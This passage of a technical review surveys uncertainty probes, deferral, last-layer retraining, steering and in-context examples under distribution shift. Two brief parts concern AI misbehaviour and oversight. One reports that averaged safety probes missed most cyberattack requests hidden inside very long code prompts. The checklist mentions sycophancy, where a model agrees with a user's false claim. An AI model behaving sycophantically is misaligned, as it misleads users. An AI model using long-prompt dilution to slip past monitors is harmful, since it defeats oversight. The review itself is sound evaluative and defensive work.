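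Back-off fails on long answers because sequence probability is at chance there, so the method replaces a weak signal with an uninformative one. Even on familiar data, it lowers the PRR from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma. Another score could replace sequence probability, but none of the untrained ones that Stacey and colleagues tried did much better on long answers. A cautious builder could send unfamiliar long answers to a person instead, but this would lower coverage.

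Back-off also depends on the distance being a good guide to familiarity, which feature-based detectors often misjudge. The published version ranks each answer against the whole test set, but a live system receives answers one at a time, so it would have to rank them against a stored sample.

### Why published claims disagree

Several papers report that their probes work well on unfamiliar data. They disagree with ProbeDrift mostly because they define unfamiliar data differently and compare against different scores.

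*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains a probe on TriviaQA and tests it out of distribution on Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions. *DUD* (2026) reports that its probe transferred well from one set of factual questions to others, and concludes that its signal is a fundamental indicator of uncertainty. In both cases the task stays the same and the subject matter changes little. ProbeDrift's closest setting involves a bigger change, from medical questions to trivia, science and reading comprehension. The positive results may be correct without giving any reason to expect the probes to work on summaries.

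The performance of a method by Vazhentsev and colleagues depends heavily on how much the test data differ from the training data. They originally tested it by leaving one dataset out of a varied training mix. Stacey and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a version that combines distances in the hidden states with sequence probability, and it did well, with a PRR of 0.59 on short answers from both Llama and Gemma. When trained only on medical questions, this version scored −0.14 on Llama and 0.00 on Gemma.

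The comparison with uncertainty heads is less fair. Shelmanov and colleagues designed the heads to check single claims within a long answer, and tested them on synthetic text from different domains. Stacey and colleagues used them to score whole answers, so the poor results in ProbeDrift don't directly contradict the original claim. The same is true of the token-level probes by Obeso and colleagues, which are meant to detect invented names, dates and other details. Stacey and colleagues used these to score whole answers too, and although the probes were trained on 10,000 examples, they scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones.

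Missing baselines explain some of the optimism about these methods. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers, 13 of which tested on unfamiliar data. Seven of those reported that their method beat every baseline on that data, but four of the seven had not compared it with a score based on token probabilities. One of the four detects high-stakes conversations, a task for which token probabilities would not be an obvious baseline. Without that comparison, ProbeDrift's own probes would have seemed reasonably good, since their PRR of 0.46 is well above chance.

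Srey and colleagues are more hopeful about transfer. They found that probes trained on public benchmarks kept a useful signal on open-ended factual text, competitive with sampling-based scores and with probes trained on a few labelled examples from the new setting. They propose starting with the benchmark-trained probes and training them further on the builder's own data. This is compatible with ProbeDrift, since a probe can keep part of its signal and still need local labels to be worth using.

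### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation of what transfers and what doesn't. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The training fitted a low-rank adapter together with a linear probe, so the models were not frozen. A model can no longer answer questions with the adapter attached, so a system would have to run each question twice.

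The experiment separates two quantities that usually go together. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any one of the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not that option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

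Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on held-out topics. On held-out medical topics, however, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

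Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included other easy sums and harder multiplications. The same model's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

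Arithmetic and medicine differ in how close they are to the training questions, but a model may also be able to predict its own accuracy more easily in arithmetic, because the size of the numbers largely determines how hard a sum is. To check whether distance matters, the researchers measured how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

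This could explain much of ProbeDrift's result for short answers. If consistency is the part of the signal that transfers, then a probe used far from its training data indirectly measures what sequence probability measures directly, so it would be unlikely to do better. This explanation is tentative because the experiments differ in several ways. ProbeDrift used frozen models and scored answers after the model had written them.

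According to Yax and colleagues, training a probe on correctness labels may not teach it to recognise a model's confident errors in general. The probe can learn where the model is reliably wrong, but mostly for questions like those in the training set. This matters because such a probe seemed the best hope of catching errors that a model repeats every time. The evidence covers multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning would give a probe more useful information.

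### Longer inputs in a deployed system

Natural shifts also arise when people use a system differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for flagging requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify prompts rather than predict wrong answers, but they have the same problem of being trained on short inputs and used on long ones. The long test prompts were mostly computer code, up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request somewhere inside.

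| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

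Simple averaging fails on long prompts because a short harmful request hardly changes the average. A 100-token request, for example, makes up about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Using only the highest-scoring token solves this but raises more false alarms, since a longer prompt is more likely to contain an odd token. The ten-token window avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

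In ProbeDrift, averaging over the answer's tokens was the most robust choice, but the answers tested were at most a few dozen words long on average. The same result may not hold for a model that writes long reports. A short window of tokens may well work better for detecting a single invented date in a twenty-page report.

Probes are worth this work mainly because they cost so little to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best ones cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that checks every prompt, with similar overall error. They also tested a combination that sent a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure. It had a lower measured error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products.

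### A checklist for a robustness claim

Stacey and colleagues recommend several tests for future papers, including strong baselines, both near and far shifts, and both short and long answers. Together with the other results, these give a reader a list of things to check when a paper claims that an add-on works on unfamiliar data:

1. What changed between the training data and the test data? Look for the names of the datasets, because "out-of-distribution" may mean only a second set of trivia questions.
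2. Does the comparison include an untrained score on the same answers? For short answers this should be sequence probability. For long ones it should also include an agreement score, since sequence probability may be at chance.
3. Does it include a plain probe on a middle layer? A new design that beats only last-layer probes may owe its lead to the layer.
4. Did the researchers test more than one size of shift? One good result with a single dataset left out doesn't show what happens on a new task.
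5. Are short and long answers reported separately? An average over both can hide a complete failure on one of them.
6. Who graded the answers? If the same model produced the training labels and the test labels, look for a second grader or a check by people.
7. Did the researchers use the unfamiliar data to choose the layer, the settings or the threshold? If so, it was no longer unfamiliar.
8. Is the lead larger than the variation between random seeds? Far from the training data, that variation can exceed 0.1 in PRR on a single dataset.
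9. Does the test include cases where an easy shortcut gives the wrong answer? Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe to detect sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples the user was right and the model agreed, so a probe that detected only agreement would have got those wrong.
10. Does the paper report where the method failed? A builder needs to know this to decide when to turn the add-on off.

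## Whether add-ons make the system more accurate

An add-on can detect errors well, even on unfamiliar data, and leave the model exactly as accurate as before. A paper that reports higher accuracy may be making any of three claims:

- The answers that the system keeps are more accurate, because it withholds the doubtful ones.
- The whole system is more accurate, because a person or another model answers whatever the first model withholds.
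- The model gives more right answers across all the shifted inputs, with no abstentions and no fallback.

A probe or detector that only reads the model can never make it more accurate across all inputs. Write $m(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$. Its accuracy on any collection of inputs $Q$ is

$$A_Q = P_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left(m(x) = y\right)$$

A component that doesn't change $m(x)$ for any input doesn't change $A_Q$ either, whether $Q$ contains photographs or drawings. If the breed classifier labels a drawing of a beagle "terrier", it will still do so after someone attaches a detector.

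Raising accuracy on the answers the system keeps is much easier than raising it across all questions. Any score that ranks errors better than chance will do it at some threshold, and the probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did so on 614 held-out answers. However, the system then answers fewer questions.

### What a fallback adds

Suppose the dog assistant receives 1,000 questions and would get 800 right (80%) on its own. It answers the 800 questions it is most sure about and gets 704 right (88%). It passes the other 200 to a vet, who gets 190 right (95%), where the assistant would have got 96 right (48%). Together they get 894 questions right, or 89.4%.

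In general, if the model keeps a share $c$ of the questions, the gain over the model alone is

$$\text{gain} = (1-c)(f - d)$$

where $f$ is the fallback's accuracy on the deferred questions and $d$ is the accuracy the model would have had on them. Here it is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.48), or 9.4 percentage points.

Only part of that gain comes from the warning signal. If the assistant passed 200 randomly chosen questions to the vet, and the vet still answered 95% of them correctly, the system would reach 83% accuracy. Three points of the gain therefore come from using the vet, and the other 6.4 come from choosing the right questions to pass on. If the questions change and the signal no longer ranks errors better than chance, those 6.4 points disappear.

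The vet's 95% also has to hold for the deferred questions, which are probably harder than average. Suppose the vet still gets 95% of the 96 questions that the model would have got right, but fewer of the 104 that it would have got wrong:

| Share of the model's 104 errors that the fallback gets right | Fallback's accuracy on deferred questions | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 89.4% |
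| 50% | 71.6% | 84.7% |
| 20% | 56.0% | 81.6% |
| 0% | 45.6% | 79.5% |

In the last row, deferring makes the system slightly worse than the model alone, which is why a second model from the same family is a risky fallback. Tan and colleagues found that models from different families tend to repeat different errors, which is encouraging, although a fallback from another family can still be wrong.

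If the fallback is right on 95% of all questions, accuracy would be higher if it answered all of them. The combined system beats the fallback alone only if the first model is more accurate than the fallback on the questions it keeps. In this example, the vet answers 800 fewer questions with deferral, but accuracy is 5.6 points lower than if the vet answered everything.

### Retraining the last layer

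To make the model itself more accurate, a builder has to change its answers. One small change is to replace only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this for classifiers that rely on cues such as the lawn behind the beagle. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

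1. Take a classifier that somebody trained in the ordinary way, and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Collect a small set of labelled images in which the cue no longer predicts the label, such as equal numbers of beagles and other breeds, on and off grass.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to this set by logistic regression.

This can only work if the frozen features represent both the dog and the lawn. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A network trained on these images classified 73.8% of images correctly in its worst group (a group is one combination of bird type and background). When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. The network had learned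 to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

The table shows accuracy before and after DFR on four benchmarks. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it indicates performance on ordinary inputs.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
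| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On every task, accuracy rose for the worst group but fell on average. The average fell because the cue is useful whenever it points to the right answer. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the cue points to the wrong one. Suppose retraining lowers the breed classifier's accuracy from 99% to 95% on the usual backgrounds and raises it from 75% to 93% on unusual ones. Overall accuracy improves only if more than 18% of the photographs have unusual backgrounds, though a builder may accept lower overall accuracy to avoid failing one group of users.

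Those classifiers had already been fine-tuned on each task. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a standard ImageNet classifier, using ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures. This took minutes on one processor.

| ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | Drawings and other renditions | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New last layer | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
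| Whole network trained on the same mixture | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

The new last layer gave nearly all of full training's benefit on renditions, but little of its benefit on corrupted photographs. A last layer can only reweight features the network already has. Even with the new layer, the classifier was wrong on almost three-quarters of the renditions.

### Later tests of last-layer retraining

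In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of groups in both the original training set and the set used to retrain the last layer. Retraining helped substantially only when the second set was better balanced than the first. On MultiNLI, ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining when both used the same mix of groups, and making the groups equal in size lowered worst-group accuracy.

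Builders often have few examples in which the cue misleads. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR with eight training images and two validation images in each of the smallest groups. Across eight such datasets, the average of the four groups' accuracies changed by −1.2 to +7.9 points. On a ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, the smallest groups had over a hundred images each and the gain was 10.2 points. The gain fell to 3.6 points when software estimated which image belonged to which group, and for four of the nine datasets the software produced no usable labels. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so a pretrained model with richer features might do better.

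The shortage gets worse when there are several cues. Two classes and one yes-or-no cue give four groups to balance, and three cues give sixteen. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also raises this problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data DFR could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues. This may be partly because networks discard useful information before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report better worst-group accuracy from a classifier that uses features from all layers.

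A recent variant needs no group labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the usual penalty on large weights. If $v_j$ is how strongly the classifier relies on direction $j$ in feature space, and $\lambda_j$ is how much the features vary along it, the penalty amounts to

$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

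Relying on a direction with 100 times the variance therefore incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Backgrounds often vary a lot, so the penalty for relying on them is small. Whitening removes this preference for high-variance directions by rescaling the features so that every $\lambda_j$ is 1.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points and improved average accuracy across equally weighted groups. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation is not a simple feature and is sometimes needed for the right answer. Whitening assumes that the high-variance directions are the misleading ones, but Stacey and colleagues found that one linear probe for predicting errors transferred better when it kept only those directions. Builders should therefore test whitening before relying on it.

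### Choosing among sampled answers

A probe that cannot change any single answer can still choose between several. The system samples $n$ answers, the probe scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the lowest predicted risk. If each sample is right with probability $p$, at least one is right with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

and *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) uses this as the accuracy of a perfect selector. With $p = 0.2$ and five samples, it is 67%. If the model repeats the same error every time, $p$ is close to zero and no selector can help.

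Real probes fall well short of this limit. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each question from Qwen3-14B and compared a probe with a majority vote, which needs no training:

| Question set | Perfect selector | Probe | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| EntityQ | 44.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| NQ-open | 69.5% | 45.8% | 49.2% |

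On TriviaQA, going from 16 samples to 32 raised the highest achievable accuracy by 1.9 points, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The extra samples included right answers that the probe failed to select. The choice of layer made a difference of less than five points.

Published results on choosing among sampled answers often cover only questions where some samples are right and others wrong, which makes the effect look larger. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe choosing among four answers was right on 34 of 39 such questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final line, was right on 35. In a second test, which required all four answers to be complete, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the surface-feature selector on 24, compared with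 20.7 expected by chance. Those 32 questions came from a set of 110, so across the whole set the probe's gain over random choice was about six points. Its lead over the surface-feature selector was under three points and could be due to chance.

A separately trained verifier can do much better on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that one reduced the selection error of a majority vote from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. These error rates again cover only puzzles with both right and wrong samples, and simple arithmetic can check a Countdown solution without a trained verifier.

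Generating 32 answers costs about 32 times as much as generating one. For the same money, a builder could often get one answer from a much larger model, or let the same model reason for longer. In Althoubi's tests, turning reasoning on more than halved the share of mathematics problems that a model usually got wrong. The probe beat a majority vote on TriviaQA by 0.7 points, a much smaller gain, although the tasks differ.

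### Shifting hidden states

Steering changes the model's computation while it produces an answer. The usual method adds a fixed vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The builder often computes $v$ by averaging the hidden states for prompts that show the desired behaviour and subtracting the average for prompts that don't. $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights stay frozen and the extra computation is negligible.

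Steering has erratic effects. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences between the two sets of hidden states pointed in similar directions, which a builder can check in advance. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three steering methods on up to 36 models, compared with only a few in the original studies. Many of the models did not improve, and some got worse.

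*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) shows that the same kind of steering can raise accuracy under one shift and lower it under another. Its vectors push a model to rely on the text in its prompt over what it learned in training. When the prompt contained updated facts that contradicted what the model had learned, accuracy rose in all the models tested. Scores on general exam questions and school mathematics mostly fell only slightly. But when the prompt contained distracting text, every steering method lowered accuracy significantly. Such a vector would help the dog assistant use a new dosage guideline, but would make its answers worse when the search tool returned a page about cats.

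An error detector could limit the damage by switching on the intervention only when an answer looks wrong. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) tested this with both steering and prompts for further reasoning. One intervention, called "Hmm", lowered accuracy by 36 points when applied to every question and by 0.6 points when applied only to flagged ones, so detection prevented nearly all the harm but did not improve accuracy. Another intervention corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the detector had flagged and turned 14 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 12 correct answers. The system could not correct most of the errors it detected, which agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found when they steered along a probe's direction.

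### Showing the model examples

The largest recent accuracy gains on pictures that conflict with a model's prior knowledge came from changing the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 example pictures with correct answers before each question. For instance, a model might see a five-legged dog and an ordinary parrot, each with its leg count, before being asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has.

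The test covered counting, colours, shapes, directions and spatial relations. Some pictures were typical, and others contradicted what a model would predict, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The examples included both kinds of picture and had a balanced mix of answers, so a model could not improve just by learning that one answer was common. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B improved by 27.2 points on the unusual pictures and 2.9 on the typical ones. The 32B version improved by 15.1 points on the unusual pictures but dropped by 1.6 on the typical ones.

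These gains are far larger than the three or four points that Alzahrani and colleagues got from warnings, blurring, longer reasoning or redirected attention. But the comparison favors the examples, because they came from the same task as the question and, where possible, half of them were unusual in the same way. A builder would have to know in advance which kind of unusual input to prepare the model for.

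The counting examples made the 32-billion-weight model 32.6 points more accurate on unusual pictures but 7.0 points less accurate on typical ones. They would raise its overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures were unusual, and few real collections of animal photographs contain that many animals with the wrong number of legs.

Examples also did not teach the model a skill it lacked. They did not reliably improve accuracy on plain pictures of 8 to 16 shapes, where no prior knowledge could mislead the model, and accuracy fell for some counts. With examples, the eight-billion-parameter model got 11.5 points worse at judging unusual directions.

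Wang and colleagues also compared five models of similar size on the whole set of typical and unusual pictures, which shows what switching models would achieve:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

Gemma-4 without examples scored higher than three of the other four models did with them. A builder using one of those three would have done better to switch to Gemma-4 than to add examples, and would also have avoided the extra memory and delay of processing 16 pictures with every question. But Gemma-4 still gained 11.5 points from the examples.
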